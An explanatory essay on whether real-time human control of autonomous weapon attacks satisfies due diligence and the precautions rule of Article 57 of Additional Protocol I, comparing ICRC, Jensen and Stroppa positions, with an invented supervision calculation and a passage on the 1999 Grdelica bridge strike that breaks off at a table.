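# When real-time human control of an attack counts as due diligence under international humanitarian law

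## What a person supervising an attack can do, and what the law means by due diligence

International humanitarian law (IHL), or the law of armed conflict, governs how the parties to a conflict may fight. Many of its rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Some require attackers to take precautions to spare civilians, such as checking a target before firing. Real-time human control may be one such precaution. It means that a person can follow an attack while it is under way and approve, change or stop it.

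Real-time human control can be very useful or useless, depending on what the supervisor can see, whether the link to the weapon works, and how much time there is to act. An officer with clear video, a working link and a minute to spare can call off a strike when a bus pulls up beside the target. An officer who sees a marked square on a screen for four seconds will probably let the strike go ahead, even though both officers may be following the same written procedure.

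The matter has become more pressing with autonomous weapon systems. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), defines these as weapons that select and strike targets without further human intervention once a person has activated them. Such a weapon strikes when its sensor readings match a target profile, which is a general description such as a shape or a radar signature, so the person who activates it does not know exactly what it will hit, or where, or when. According to the ICRC, almost all the autonomous weapons now in use have an operator who supervises them in real time and can intervene, and armies typically use them against missiles, radars and warships, mostly in places without civilians. The ICRC also warns that armies are widening the range of targets and situations in which they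 use these weapons.

### One attack, from planning to impact

Suppose a commander wants to destroy an enemy air-defence radar beside a country road and chooses a loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until its sensors pick up something that matches its target profile. The details of this attack are invented, but its stages come from *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin, Davison and colleagues, 2020), a joint study by the ICRC and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. The study took them from a United Nations expert group.

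Planning can take hours or days. The staff compare images and intercepted signals to make sure the radar is real and belongs to the enemy, and they estimate who else is likely to be on the road at different times of day. Then they set limits. The drone may attack only radars that emit this type of signal, inside a square three kilometres wide, for forty minutes, and never within 300 metres of the clinic down the road. They might also close the road. Boulanin and colleagues class the limits on signal, area and time as control over the weapon's parameters, and the closed road as control over its environment. Human supervision during the flight is a third kind of control, and the only one that works in real time.

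At activation, the operator arms the drone and the search begins. The ICRC and Boulanin and colleagues both hold that the attack, in the legal sense, starts at this point. Boulanin and colleagues reason that anything in the area that fits the profile is now in danger. Other lawyers say the attack starts when the weapon detects or selects a target. If activation starts the attack, the people who activate the drone must already have judged every strike it could make anywhere in the square during the forty minutes, and must have allowed for the changes they could reasonably foresee.

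Circumstances can change while the drone is in flight. The radar crew may drive their vehicle into the village, or a bus may stop next to it. A supervisor with a video link can respond by waiting, steering the drone away or aborting. How much this helps depends on the window for intervention, which is the time between the moment a problem becomes visible and the last moment at which someone can still stop the strike. If the bus arrives 40 seconds before impact and the drone cannot turn away in its last 5 seconds, the window is 35 seconds. In that time the supervisor has to spot the bus, understand what it means, decide, and get a command to the drone. If the camera turns to the road only 12 seconds before impact, the window is 7 seconds. If the enemy jams the link, the supervisor cannot intervene at all.

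After impact, this kind of control can no longer protect the people on the road, but the staff can still study what the drone hit and correct the profile before launching another.

### Three arrangements of control

Armies can give the person three different roles, and the differences are easiest to see by asking what happens if that person does nothing.

Under *approval*, the machine may find and track a target, but it does not strike unless a person says yes. In 2020, Boulanin and colleagues described robotic sentry guns that worked this way. The guns detected intruders automatically, and people in a control centre then decided whether to fire.

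Under *veto*, the weapon strikes by itself while a person watches and can stop it, so if that person is asleep, the strike goes ahead. Ships carry fast-firing guns of this kind against incoming missiles, and some armoured vehicles have similar systems against rockets.

Under *advance control*, people choose the place, time and target profile before activation, and nobody can intervene afterwards. The landmine is the oldest example. Armies tried to make up for the lack of supervision with fences and warning signs, but these did too little to protect civilians, and in 1997 states agreed on a treaty banning anti-personnel mines.

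The three arrangements can't be reliably ranked from safest to most dangerous, because they determine who has to act but not whether that person knows enough to act well. Approval does have one solid advantage, which is that the target is left untouched if the link breaks or the operator is distracted. With a veto, the same failure leaves the weapon free to fire unless it is designed to abort when it loses contact. But a person who must approve a proposal every few seconds may examine each one less closely than a person who watches a single weapon for half an hour, ready to abort.

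Advance control is the form of control least suited to a changing scene. A warship at sea remains a warship while the weapon searches, so a judgement made at activation will usually still hold at impact. But a house that soldiers use as a firing position becomes an ordinary house when they leave, so a judgement about it may no longer hold at impact. Boulanin and colleagues conclude that supervision during the attack seems necessary in all but the most static and predictable settings.

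The terms in this field are unsettled, so news reports are likely to be confusing. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* points out that people routinely confuse semi-autonomous weapons, which roughly correspond to approval, with operator-supervised ones, which correspond to veto. Under the ICRC's definition, a weapon whose strikes a person can veto is still autonomous, because it selects and strikes targets unless someone intervenes. Software that only proposes targets falls outside that definition, although the person who approves its proposals faces many of the same difficulties.

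### The three rules, and what "feasible" means

Three rules of IHL determine what a supervisor should look for. *Distinction* requires attackers to tell combatants from civilians and military objectives from civilian objects, and to direct attacks only at combatants, military objectives and civilians taking a direct part in the fighting. *Proportionality* forbids an attack on a lawful target if the attacker can expect it to cause civilian harm excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. *Precautions* are the practical steps that support the other two rules: verifying the target, choosing weapons and methods that reduce civilian harm, and cancelling or suspending an attack when it becomes apparent that it would break the rules. Lawyers disagree about whether the duty to cancel or suspend an attack obliges anyone to keep watching it.

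Attackers are required to take only *feasible* precautions, meaning those that are practicable, or practically possible, in all the circumstances at the time, including humanitarian and military considerations. For example, an army with a surveillance drone already over the radar can easily look once more before it fires, and would need a good reason not to. An army under fire, with no drone in the air, may have to rely on an image from the morning. Attackers are judged on what they knew, or could have found out, before the strike, not on hindsight.

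People can disagree about what is "practicable", since every precaution has some disadvantage. Supervision requires a radio link, which the enemy can detect, and takes time, during which the target may escape. The definition lets a commander weigh these disadvantages, but it also requires weighing the danger to the people on the bus, so a commander can't call a measure infeasible merely because it is inconvenient.

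### Due diligence as a duty to make an effort

International lawyers distinguish an *obligation of result*, which requires a state to bring about or avoid a particular outcome, from an *obligation of conduct*, which requires it to make the effort that one could reasonably expect. A state that has made that effort has complied with an obligation of conduct even if the harm occurs. Due diligence is the standard by which lawyers measure the effort. *'Handle with Care'* (Coco and Dias, 2024) describes it as a flexible standard of conduct within many separate duties to protect, and includes the IHL rules on precautions among those duties.

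The idea of due diligence grew out of disputes between neighbours. In the *Island of Palmas* arbitration of 1928, the tribunal held that a state with sovereignty over a territory must also protect the rights of other states there. The best-known case is *Corfu Channel*. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in Albanian waters, and many sailors died. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 without needing to find that it had laid the mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about them and could have acted, but did nothing to warn the ships. It held that a state must not knowingly allow acts on its territory that violate the rights of other states. The same court later applied this reasoning to pollution, in *Pulp Mills*, and to the duty to prevent genocide, in the case that Bosnia brought over the killings of the 1990s.

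Under this case law, states must act reasonably within their means, and Coco and Dias stress that they do not have to do the impossible. They must, however, acquire the minimum machinery of government needed to act at all. A state can also be responsible for what it should have known as well as for what it knew. Because AI systems are known to fail in situations they were not trained for, Coco and Dias infer that a state that permits their use in such situations may have to answer as if it had known of the danger. The same reasoning could extend to human operators. An army whose own exercises show that operators approve nearly every proposal would have trouble arguing, after a disaster, that it had relied on their judgement.

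*Corfu Channel* is only partly comparable to an attack. Albania was at fault for failing to warn of a danger on its territory, whoever had created it, whereas in an attack a state's own forces fire the weapon. Some rules of IHL also don't depend on effort, and a deliberate attack on civilians is unlawful however much care was taken beforehand. But precautions can be judged as Albania's conduct was, by asking what the attackers could reasonably have done to prevent the mistake and whether they did it. Neither hitting the wrong house nor having a supervisor present is enough on its own to decide whether they complied.

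### What supervision prevents: a calculation

Some arithmetic makes this more definite. All the numbers are invented. An army carries out 1,000 attacks under supervision, and in 50 of them the weapon is heading for a wrong target. A supervisor can prevent one of these strikes only if three things are true: the error shows up in what the supervisor can see, the supervisor notices it, and there is still time to act. Multiplying the shares gives the number of strikes prevented:

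wrong targets × share visible × share noticed × share with time to act

Suppose the error is visible in half of the cases, the supervisor notices 60% of the visible errors, and there is time to act in 80% of the cases noticed. Another supervisor, with the same job and the same screen, tends to follow the machine and notices only 10% of the visible errors.

| | Attentive supervisor | Supervisor who follows the machine |
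|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a wrong target | 50 | 50 |
| Error visible | 25 | 25 |
| Error noticed | 15 | 2.5 |
| Strike prevented | 12 | 2 |
| Wrong target struck anyway | 38 | 48 |

In both columns, a supervisor watched all 1,000 attacks and had the power to stop each one, so a written description of the precaution would be the same. But one supervisor prevented 12 wrongful strikes and the other prevented 2.

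Even the attentive supervisor fails to stop attacks on 38 wrong targets. A supervisor who noticed every visible error would prevent 20 such attacks, and one who also had unlimited time would prevent 25. In the other 25 cases, nothing on the screen shows that the target is wrong. To prevent any of those, the army has to supply independent information, meaning evidence about the target that does not come from the machine whose output the supervisor is checking. A second camera or a call to an observer on the ground might provide it. If the supervisor sees only the machine's own label, the share of errors that are visible falls towards zero, and so does the number the supervisor can prevent.

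Supervisors also stop attacks they should have let through. If that happens in 2% of the 950 correct attacks, the army loses 19 lawful attacks. The attentive supervisor then intervenes 31 times and is right 12 times. Whether this is acceptable depends on what the strikes are for. An army can often repeat a stopped attack on a parked radar an hour later, but a ship that wrongly holds its fire against an incoming missile may not get another chance. These losses are among the military considerations in the definition of feasibility, and they are one reason Coco and Dias, who generally favour human control, warn against taking it to an extreme. They would decide how much to delegate based on the machine's likely accuracy and on how serious and how probable the harm is.

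Boulanin and colleagues describe three weaknesses of human supervisors, which fit into this arithmetic fairly well. People who trust a system too much stop checking it, which lowers the share of errors noticed. Psychologists call this automation bias, and experiments have measured it. People who trust the system too little override it without good reason, which raises the 2%. People who have sat idle for hours can't take in a sudden emergency fast enough, so a window that looks long enough turns out to be too short. The factors probably also depend on one another. Errors that appear late are harder both to notice and to act on, so simply multiplying the factors may overstate the supervisor's effectiveness.

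The number of staff also matters. Boulanin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb from the robotics researchers Robin Murphy and Jennifer Burke that calls for one person for each vehicle, one for each payload, and one safety officer. A single drone with a single warhead would need three people, and ten such drones would need 21. By this rule, an army that puts one operator in charge of ten drones is 20 people short, even though a human is still involved.

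*Effective control* is control that lowers the risk of harm. *Nominal control* exists in the procedure but does not change what the weapon does, either because the supervisor lacks a link to the weapon, time to act or a view of the attack, or because the supervisor has all three and still follows the machine. Coco and Dias conclude that human oversight is a measure of due diligence only if the human is effective at reducing the risk. Otherwise, they call it "a charade", a word they borrow from an earlier writer.

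The calculation suggests that this is a matter of degree. The supervisor prevents two strikes, and if keeping one adds almost no burden, an army would have a hard time justifying the removal of even this poor safeguard. The ten-strike difference between the two columns is a harder question for the army. If better training or a slower tempo would have prevented those strikes, and either was practicable, the army fell short of due diligence even though a person was watching throughout.

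Nominal control can also increase the number of wrongful strikes. Suppose planners check targets a little less carefully because they know someone will be watching, and the number of wrong targets rises from 50 to 55. The supervisor who follows the machine still prevents about 2. That leaves some 53 wrongful strikes, three more than if there had been no supervisor and the planners had kept up their checks. If they had spent the same effort on a tighter target profile and reduced the 50 to 35, they would have prevented 15, more than the attentive supervisor does.

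## Does the rule on precautions require a person to watch the attack?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I does not explicitly require anyone to watch an attack, and the words "human" and "control" do not appear in it. Any duty to supervise would have to follow from the duties the article does contain. Lawyers who have analysed those duties clause by clause disagree about whether they imply one.

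### The duties one by one

The Protocol binds only the states that have joined it, and the United States, Israel and Iran have not. Customary law also binds states outside the treaty. It consists of practices that states generally follow because they regard them as legally required. The ICRC pairs each duty in the first three paragraphs of Article 57 with a rule from its own study of customary law:

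| Duty | Article 57 | Customary rule |
|---|---|---|
| Take constant care to spare civilians | 57(1) | 15 |
| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a)(i) | 16 |
| Choose means and methods that avoid or minimise civilian harm | 57(2)(a)(ii) | 17 |
| Assess the expected harm and refrain from disproportionate attacks | 57(2)(a)(iii) | 18 |
| Cancel or suspend an attack when an error becomes apparent | 57(2)(b) | 19 |
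| Warn civilians, unless circumstances do not permit | 57(2)(c) | 20 |
| Among similar targets, attack the one least dangerous to civilians | 57(3) | 21 |

The study is only evidence of customary law, but *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen 2020) also treats the precautions in Article 57(2) as binding on every state, even though Jensen, an American law professor, disagrees with the ICRC about much else. A state therefore gains little on this point by staying outside the Protocol. However, under the treaty an attack "shall be cancelled or suspended" once the error becomes apparent, whereas the customary rule requires attackers to do *everything feasible* to cancel or suspend it.

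*Constant care* comes closest to a duty to keep watching. It covers military operations as a whole, including movements in which nobody fires a shot. The Tallinn Manual 2.0, an expert guide to the law of cyber operations that Jensen helped to write, interprets "constant" as requiring awareness of the situation at all times, not only during preparation. An army that ignored a live picture of the target area would have trouble showing that it had taken constant care. It's less clear that a person must have this awareness. Two other lawyers, Chris Jenks and Rain Liivoja, give the example of an unmanned aircraft that must not crash into civilian property when it loses contact with its operator. In that case, the care comes from the aircraft's design, which has to work when nobody is in control.

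Verification is a duty of "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The ICRC holds that they must use current information from all sources reasonably available, and must keep collecting it up to the launch and, as far as feasible, during the attack. In the example of the drone and the roadside radar, the staff could not rely on the morning's images if a camera over the road would show that the radar had moved.

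The person at the camera may not be one of those who "plan or decide". At the conference that drafted the Protocol, the Swiss delegation complained that the phrase might burden junior soldiers with responsibilities that belong to the high command, and several other delegations had similar concerns. According to a 1987 commentary that Jensen quotes, a very large majority nevertheless wanted one provision for all situations, including close combat, where junior officers may have to take such decisions. The high command then has to train them to do so. On this view, a supervisor with authority to abort shares in the decision. A technician who can only report a problem has a smaller role but is not free to ignore what the screen shows. The Tallinn experts, writing about cyber attacks, held that people who merely carry out an attack must still take appropriate steps if they learn that the target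 may be protected.

The choice of *means and methods* determines whether anyone can watch the attack. A supervisor can't add a camera or an abort command to a missile in flight, so the army can take this precaution only when it picks the weapon.

*Proportionality* requires a forecast of civilian harm and military advantage, and a person watching the attack can correct only the first. If the staff expected an empty road and the supervisor sees a full bus, the expected civilian harm has gone up. The expected military advantage can also change, but a video feed won't show it. The ICRC gives the example of loitering weapons sent against several radars as part of one assault on an air-defence system, where planners may consider that larger aim when valuing each strike. If the rest of the system has already collapsed when the last drone finds its radar, destroying that radar may bring very little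 advantage, and a supervisor who hears nothing about the wider battle cannot know this.

Most of the dispute concerns the remaining duty, to *cancel or suspend* an attack. This duty arises once it "becomes apparent" that the target is not military or that the likely civilian harm would be excessive. On a narrow reading, anyone who learns of such an error must stop the attack, but nobody has to look for one. The problem is that an army could then avoid the duty by switching off the screen. On a broader reading, attackers must make sure they are able to learn of errors. But the clause on cancelling does not mention any such effort, and it does not specify the person or machine to whom the error must become apparent.

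The duty to look probably comes from constant care and verification, and the duty to stop from the clause on cancelling an attack. If so, the duty to look, like the duty to verify, extends only to what is feasible. An army with a usable camera has to use it, but an army does not breach Article 57 merely because the enemy jammed its link and it could see nothing. It may still have to explain why it chose a weapon that depended on the link.

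### The ICRC's case for human judgement

The ICRC begins from the premise that states and armed groups are abstract entities, so people have to carry out their legal obligations. In its view, a machine may do technical work such as measuring and matching, but a person must still judge whether the attack is lawful and whether the machine's work is good enough to rely on in deciding that. The person remains accountable for those judgments.

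The legal status of a person or object often depends on facts that sensors do not record. A civilian who steals weapons from a military base to help the enemy is taking a direct part in the fighting and may be attacked while doing so, but one who steals them to sell remains protected. To a sensor, a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender can look much like one about to shoulder it. Even a white flag is ambiguous, since some states regard it as a sign of surrender and others as a request to talk. Similarly, a weapon set to strike utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over may also strike similar trucks full of fleeing civilians.

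That is an argument for human judgement but not necessarily for supervision, since a commander could make the judgement carefully at activation and then walk away. The ICRC replies that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, and it cites the duty to cancel. That duty continues after the order to attack, so it would serve little purpose if the attacker's precautions ended with the order. The ICRC concludes that designers must make autonomous weapons so that the user can monitor the situation and deactivate the weapon in time.

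The ICRC allows for weapons that the user cannot monitor or stop, provided they can destroy or neutralise themselves and have a backup mechanism that deactivates them once they no longer serve their military purpose. It therefore does not hold that existing law requires a person to watch every attack, though it also does not accept that a self-destruct mechanism alone satisfies the duty to take precautions.

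The ICRC's most important argument on this question is that feasible precautions include those that would have been feasible with another weapon or method. If a system finds and strikes targets within half a second, an army might defend a mistake by saying that no operator could have intervened in time and that Article 57 requires only feasible precautions. The ICRC rejects this defence because the army chose a weapon that fast. If the army could practicably have used a slower weapon that allowed a person to intervene and so minimise civilian harm, the rules on precautions may have required it to do so. The same applies to a weapon whose use makes it impossible to warn civilians. Otherwise, an army could avoid one precaution after another by buying faster weapons.

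States have given the ICRC some support. A United Nations expert group affirmed in 2019 that human judgement is essential to the lawful use of these weapons, and 70 states issued a joint statement in 2022 on the need for appropriate human control, judgement and involvement. But a commander who sets strict limits before launch also exercises judgement and is involved, so neither statement amounts to a duty to supervise the flight. The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about what existing law requires, which is partly why it wants a new treaty. An opponent can object that a treaty would be unnecessary if Article 57 already imposed this duty. The objection is not decisive, since states often spell out in detail what a general rule already implies, but it does show that the ICRC's interpretation is not yet generally accepted.

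### Jensen and Ney's case that control is only a means

Jensen draws the opposite conclusion from the same clauses. Jensen argues that they require an analysis of whether the target is military, which weapon will do least harm, and whether the expected harm is excessive, but don't require a human to carry it out. Jensen asks for the best possible application of the law, rather than the best humanly possible application that others would ask for.

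Paul Ney, then General Counsel of the US Department of Defense, made the same argument in a speech in Israel in May 2019, which Jensen quotes at length. Ney saw "nothing intrinsically valuable about manually operating a weapon system". In his view, the aims of the treaties are distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, and human control is useful when it serves those aims. He also expected autonomy to make weapons more accurate, and warned against new principles that would stigmatise a technology that could improve compliance.

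This argument has humanitarian force. If a machine can tell ambulances from troop carriers more reliably than a tired operator, a rule that gives the operator the last word would lead to avoidable deaths. Masahiro Kurosaki, another lawyer on whom Jensen relies, makes a related point about proportionality. Lawyers judge proportionality by what a reasonable military commander would have decided, but they adopted that standard because only commanders made such decisions. Kurosaki thinks the principle could adapt to a machine that applied it well.

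Jensen also argues that critics romanticise how armies already fight, using an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot receives a target that a targeting cell, including a lawyer, has already reviewed. Clouds hide the target, so the pilot relies on the briefing, the aircraft's computer and the bomb's guidance system, and releases the bomb without seeing what it will hit. The pilot gathers no intelligence and does no legal analysis. If this attack is lawful, the person who releases the weapon doesn't have to be the one who exercises judgement. Ekelhof describes military control as distributed across many people.

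The example does show that having a person release the weapon is not what makes an attack careful, but it is a weaker argument for weapons that choose their own targets. In Ekelhof's case, the pilot could rely on a colleague who had examined that particular building and approved an attack on it. When a drone searches an area of countryside for anything that fits a target profile, nobody in the chain has examined the particular vehicle it strikes.

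Jensen's conclusion is also conditional. No state may use an autonomous weapon that can't apply the rules on distinction, proportionality and precautions, and every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, whether the evidence for doing so comes from outside or from its own sensors. Jensen assumed for the sake of argument in 2020 that machines did not yet have human-like judgement. If a particular machine can't do the analysis these rules require, the army must keep people involved or not use the weapon. Jensen and the ICRC would probably often reach the same verdict on a given weapon and disagree mostly about the reason.

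Their lasting disagreement is over a machine that performs well, so it matters how anyone would establish its performance. Testers can show a machine ten thousand pictures of tanks and tractors and count its mistakes. Testing proportionality judgements is much harder, because there are no agreed answers to how many civilian deaths would be excessive for a given bridge. The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, whom Jensen also quotes, points out that a system learns from precise labels, which can hardly exist for legal terms that may be vague on purpose. The case for relying on machines is therefore much stronger for recognising warships than for judging whether civilian deaths would be excessive.

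On Jensen's reading, Article 57 requires the analysis, so an attack carried out without any would not comply even if it happened to hit the right target. Jensen and Ney deny only that a person has to perform the analysis.

### Control counts only if it is effective

A recent article takes an intermediate position in the law on autonomous cyber capabilities, meaning software that carries out tasks in computer networks without real-time human control. It accepts real-time control as a measure of due diligence only when that control effectively reduces the risk of harm. The publication list in Sant'Anna School of Advanced Studies' *Marta Stroppa* credits the article to Stroppa and gives its publication as the *International Review of the Red Cross*, 2026.

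Coco and Dias had applied much the same test to AI in general, and Stroppa ties it to Article 57. Stroppa can agree with Ney that a human presence has no value in itself, but also holds, with the ICRC, that the law can require it, because human control may be the only available precaution in most circumstances. Stroppa allows for lawful attacks without human control, for instance against a validated military target with no connection to civilian systems, in surroundings that do not change. For Stroppa, the degree of control needed depends on the software's design, the circumstances of its use and its environment.

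The effectiveness of supervision is best judged before the strike, by whether it could be expected to lower the risk to civilians, because Article 57 applies to decisions as people make them. By that test, a trained supervisor with a clear picture and thirty seconds to act is an effective safeguard, even if low sun hides a civilian bus during one attack. Supervision is a poor safeguard when the person has four seconds and a marked square on the screen, even if a lucky guess stops one bad strike. It also makes more sense to assess a procedure over many attacks, since a single result is weak evidence of how well it works.

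The criterion determines whether control counts as a precaution, but not whether the army had to provide it. An army must provide control only if it is also feasible and can reduce a remaining risk. A supervisor adds less protection when soldiers have closed the road and searched the houses than on an open road with buses. The law does not oblige an army to add safeguards that bring no further protection.

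There is some doubt about whether Stroppa is describing the law or proposing to change it. Stroppa's doctoral thesis, *Autonomous cyber capabilities in the use of force and conduct of hostilities* (2024), proposed human control based on due diligence *de lege ferenda*, that is, as the law ought to be. The 2026 article presents due diligence as a framework that IHL already offers, and says that states have to retain some control as part of it. It also notes the absence of publicly reported state practice on the matter. A scholar can reach a firmer view in two years, and Article 57 already binds states. But reading "take all feasible precautions" as "keep a person in control of this software" is still an interpretation, and a state that rejected it could cite the 2024 thesis.

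### Whether "due diligence" adds anything to Article 57

A sceptic might accept all this and still consider the concept of due diligence unnecessary, because Article 57 already requires constant care and feasible precautions. The ICRC's argument about alternative weapons rests on that wording alone.

The term also has a different history. UNIDIR's *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), an announcement from the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, uses it in the sense familiar from *Corfu Channel* and adds that states have recognised due diligence in cybersecurity as part of a *voluntary* framework. ICRC's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025) uses it for a state's obligation in armed conflict to try to prevent violations of IHL by civilian hackers and technology companies. Using the same term for an attacker's own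 duties could make a binding rule look optional, or suggest that a reasonable effort excuses an attack that was unlawful from the start.

These are good reasons to be careful with the term, but it is meant to describe the kind of duty that much of Article 57 already contains, not to add another. It also brings with it a body of reasoning about how to judge an effort. For instance, asking what a state should have known directs attention to the months before an attack, and to whether anyone acted on what the army's exercises had shown about its supervisors. Lawyers could reach the same questions from the word "feasible", but that word tends to direct attention to the commander's options in the last few minutes.

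The comparison with due diligence is useful, but Article 57 governs where the two differ. If a supervisor sees that the target is a school in ordinary use and can stop the attack, the supervisor must stop it, and having been diligent up to that point is not a defence for going ahead.

### Choosing a weapon that nobody can recall

Article 57 requires attackers to cancel an attack that has gone wrong, but armies have always used weapons they cannot call back. In a passage Jensen quotes, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre trace the problem back to the first human who threw a rock in anger. Nobody thinks the Protocol implicitly outlawed artillery. Jensen's solution is that the duty to cancel applies until launch, after which an attack by missile or shell can no longer be cancelled.

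That seems right as far as it goes, and the customary wording supports it, since attackers need only do what is feasible. The treaty's plain "shall" is harder to reconcile with this view, but a duty to do the impossible would make little sense there either. Choosing such a weapon therefore shortens the time in which anyone can carry out the duty to cancel, but the duty remains.

The attacker has still given up the ability to call off the attack, and the duty to choose means and methods carefully applies to that choice. The longer the judgement made at launch has to hold, the more the attacker gives up. A shell that lands after thirty seconds leaves little time for a bus to arrive, and the gunners know where they aimed it, whereas a drone that searches for forty minutes leaves plenty of time, and its users don't know which object it will strike. This may be why Jensen can excuse the shell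 while requiring autonomous weapons to be able to abort, although the article does not explain the difference. The rock and the catapult are poor precedents for a weapon that selects its target after launch.

The choice does not automatically breach Article 57, because the test is expected civilian harm, not whether the weapon can be recalled. In the invented calculation, the attentive supervisor reduced the number of wrong targets struck from 50 to 38 in every 1,000 attacks. If an unstoppable weapon would strike only 20 wrong targets in the same attacks, with no more harm from each, it is the more careful choice, and Ney's argument applies. If it would strike 45, the army needs a good military reason for using it, and the ICRC's argument applies. But if the only available supervisor is the one who follows the machine and lets 48 wrong targets be struck, the weapon that strikes 45 is slightly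 better. The comparison is between whole procedures, including the supervisors an army actually has.

Feasibility varies with what a commander has at hand, and a well-equipped force will more often have a safer option. Critics of the alternative-weapon argument could therefore object that it would oblige a rich army to use its best guided weapon every time and leave a poor army free to fire unguided rockets. But the commander may also consider that only six recallable missiles are left, or that the slower weapon would expose its crew to enemy fire, and the ICRC says only that the rules *may* require the other weapon. An alternative that arrives too late would not help a ship facing an incoming missile. The poor army remains bound by the ban on indiscriminate attacks, whatever it can afford.

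A harder case is a government that buys only weapons that cannot be stopped after launch. Its commanders never have an alternative, so none of them makes a bad choice of weapon on the day of the attack. Article 57 does not easily cover the purchasing decision, because its duties on weapon choice apply to those who plan or decide upon a particular attack. The language of due diligence may help here, because Coco and Dias hold that a state must acquire the minimum machinery it needs to meet its duties.

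### When the army omits control and nobody gets hurt

Suppose an army has a working video link and a trained operator who is free to watch, but launches a drone at a radar with the screen switched off. The drone destroys the radar, and nobody else is within a kilometre. The army may still have breached the rule on precautions, even though the attack harmed no civilians.

An attacker can breach most of the duties in Article 57 even if no one is harmed, just as a driver who runs a red light at an empty crossing still breaks the traffic rules. CCDCOE's *Principle of precautions*, an entry in an online guide to cyber law from a NATO-affiliated research centre in Estonia, classes precautions as positive obligations, which means that parties must take certain protective steps.

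An attacker who launches an attack without having done what was feasible to protect civilians breaches Article 57, even if no civilian is harmed. The article requires particular conduct from the attacker, who must verify targets, choose means and methods, assess the expected civilian harm, and cancel the attack if necessary. The duty to prevent genocide works differently. In the case that Bosnia brought over the killings of the 1990s, the International Court of Justice held in 2007 that a state is responsible for failing to prevent genocide only if genocide actually takes place. Because that duty was to prevent an event, a crime by others, the text of Article 57 is a better guide here than an analogy with older due-diligence cases.

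The readings lead to different conclusions about the switched-off screen. On the ICRC's view, the army probably breached its duty, because it could feasibly have collected information during the attack and didn't. On Jensen's view, the army omitted no precaution if the drone could detect a change and abort as well as the operator could. For Stroppa, the answer would depend on whether the operator could have been expected to reduce the risk. If the operator would have had a clear view of the road and half a minute to act, switching off the screen was a breach. If the screen would have shown only the machine's own label for four seconds, switching it off removed nothing that should count as diligence, though the army might still have to explain why it had not provided something better.

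It also matters whether the army knew before launch that the drone was the only thing for miles. Supervision may have been unnecessary if reliable information showed that the area was empty and would stay empty. Without that knowledge, the army was just lucky that nothing else was there.

### Who answers for the omission

A breach of Article 57 by members of the armed forces is a breach by their state, which must stop the conduct if it is continuing and may have to give assurances that it will not happen again. Article 91 of the Protocol adds that a party to the conflict is responsible for all acts by members of its armed forces and must pay compensation "if the case demands". The breach in the empty-road example caused no damage to compensate, so it would lead at most to a formal acknowledgement and a change of procedure. It would probably never come to light, since investigations tend to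 begin with casualties.

Criminal responsibility is narrower, because the most serious crimes under the Protocol require wilful conduct, and a failure to watch a screen will seldom meet that standard. This is one reason people worry that autonomous weapons leave nobody accountable. Jensen answers that the duty-holders include the commanders who send the weapon into battle, and would extend responsibility to those who develop, review and approve it. Jensen also takes up a proposal by the lawyer Laura Dickinson to rely more on administrative accountability, meaning inquiries, disciplinary measures and reforms within the armed forces. These don't require proof of criminal intent, and they can deal with a bad procedure before it kills anyone.

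Nominal control adds to the difficulty of obtaining compensation when people die. Under the 2007 judgment, a state could not escape responsibility by proving that its best efforts would have failed, because its duty was to make the effort. But the court would award financial compensation only if it was sufficiently certain that the effort would have averted the killings. It was not, so it awarded no money.

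Suppose a court applied the same reasoning to an unsupervised strike on a house. In the invented figures, even the attentive supervisor prevents only 12 of 50 wrongful strikes, so the chance that supervision would have saved the house is about one in four. The family could show that the army breached Article 57 by omitting a feasible and useful precaution, yet fail to show that the omission caused the loss of their home. The best evidence on both points would be records of what supervisors see and how often they intervene, and the army holds those records.

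## Strikes watched on live video: the Grdelica bridge in 1999 and Kabul in 2021

Two American strikes left an unusually detailed public record of what the people in control could see and when. One hit a passenger train in Serbia in 1999, and the other a parked car in a family's courtyard in Kabul in 2021. In both strikes, the attackers had live video and could have held back.

### The seconds before the first bomb

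On 12 April 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American F-15E attacked a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge in southern Serbia. NATO described the bridge as part of a supply route to Serbian forces in Kosovo. A passenger train from Belgrade came onto the bridge while the first bomb was in flight, and the bomb hit the train. The crew circled back and aimed a second bomb at the other end of the bridge, and that bomb also hit the train.

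The main legal assessment is the *Final Report to the Prosecutor* (2000), by a committee advising the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). The committee worked only from documents and put the death toll at ten or more. Human Rights Watch, whose researchers visited the site, counted 20, including five unidentified bodies and three missing people. The committee called the bombs laser-guided, but Human Rights Watch identified the weapon as an AGM-130, which carries a camera in its nose, and a senior Pentagon official also described a weapon of that type. Amnesty International's *"Collateral Damage" or Unlawful Killings?* (2000) cites a press report that satellites guide the AGM-130 at first, and that a crew member can steer it using video from its camera as it nears the target.

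The day after the attack, General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe, said that the pilot had noticed the train with less than a second to go. Clark showed the video, in which the train seemed to appear suddenly. The following January, CBS News' *Did NATO Alter Bombing Tape?* reported that the tape had run at nearly three times normal speed. Officials blamed a technical error in converting the footage. NATO had confirmed the error after questions arose in October, and the US Air Force had seen no reason to announce it.

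The *Frankfurter Rundschau*, the German newspaper that broke the story, worked out a more realistic estimate of how long the crew had, which the World Socialist Web Site (2000), a partisan source, quotes. On the tape, 2.3 seconds pass between the train's clear appearance and the impact, which would mean the train was travelling at 300 kilometres per hour, faster than any Serbian train could go. At 100 kilometres per hour, it would have taken three times as long, or 6.9 seconds, to cover the same stretch of track. The newspaper thought even 100 was probably too high. At 70 kilometres per hour, the crew would have had almost ten seconds.

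| Estimate | Time before the first impact |
|---|---|
| Clark, the day after the attack | Under 1 second |
| The video as NATO showed it | 2.3 seconds |
| *Frankfurter Rundschau*, for a train at 100 km/h | 6.9 seconds |
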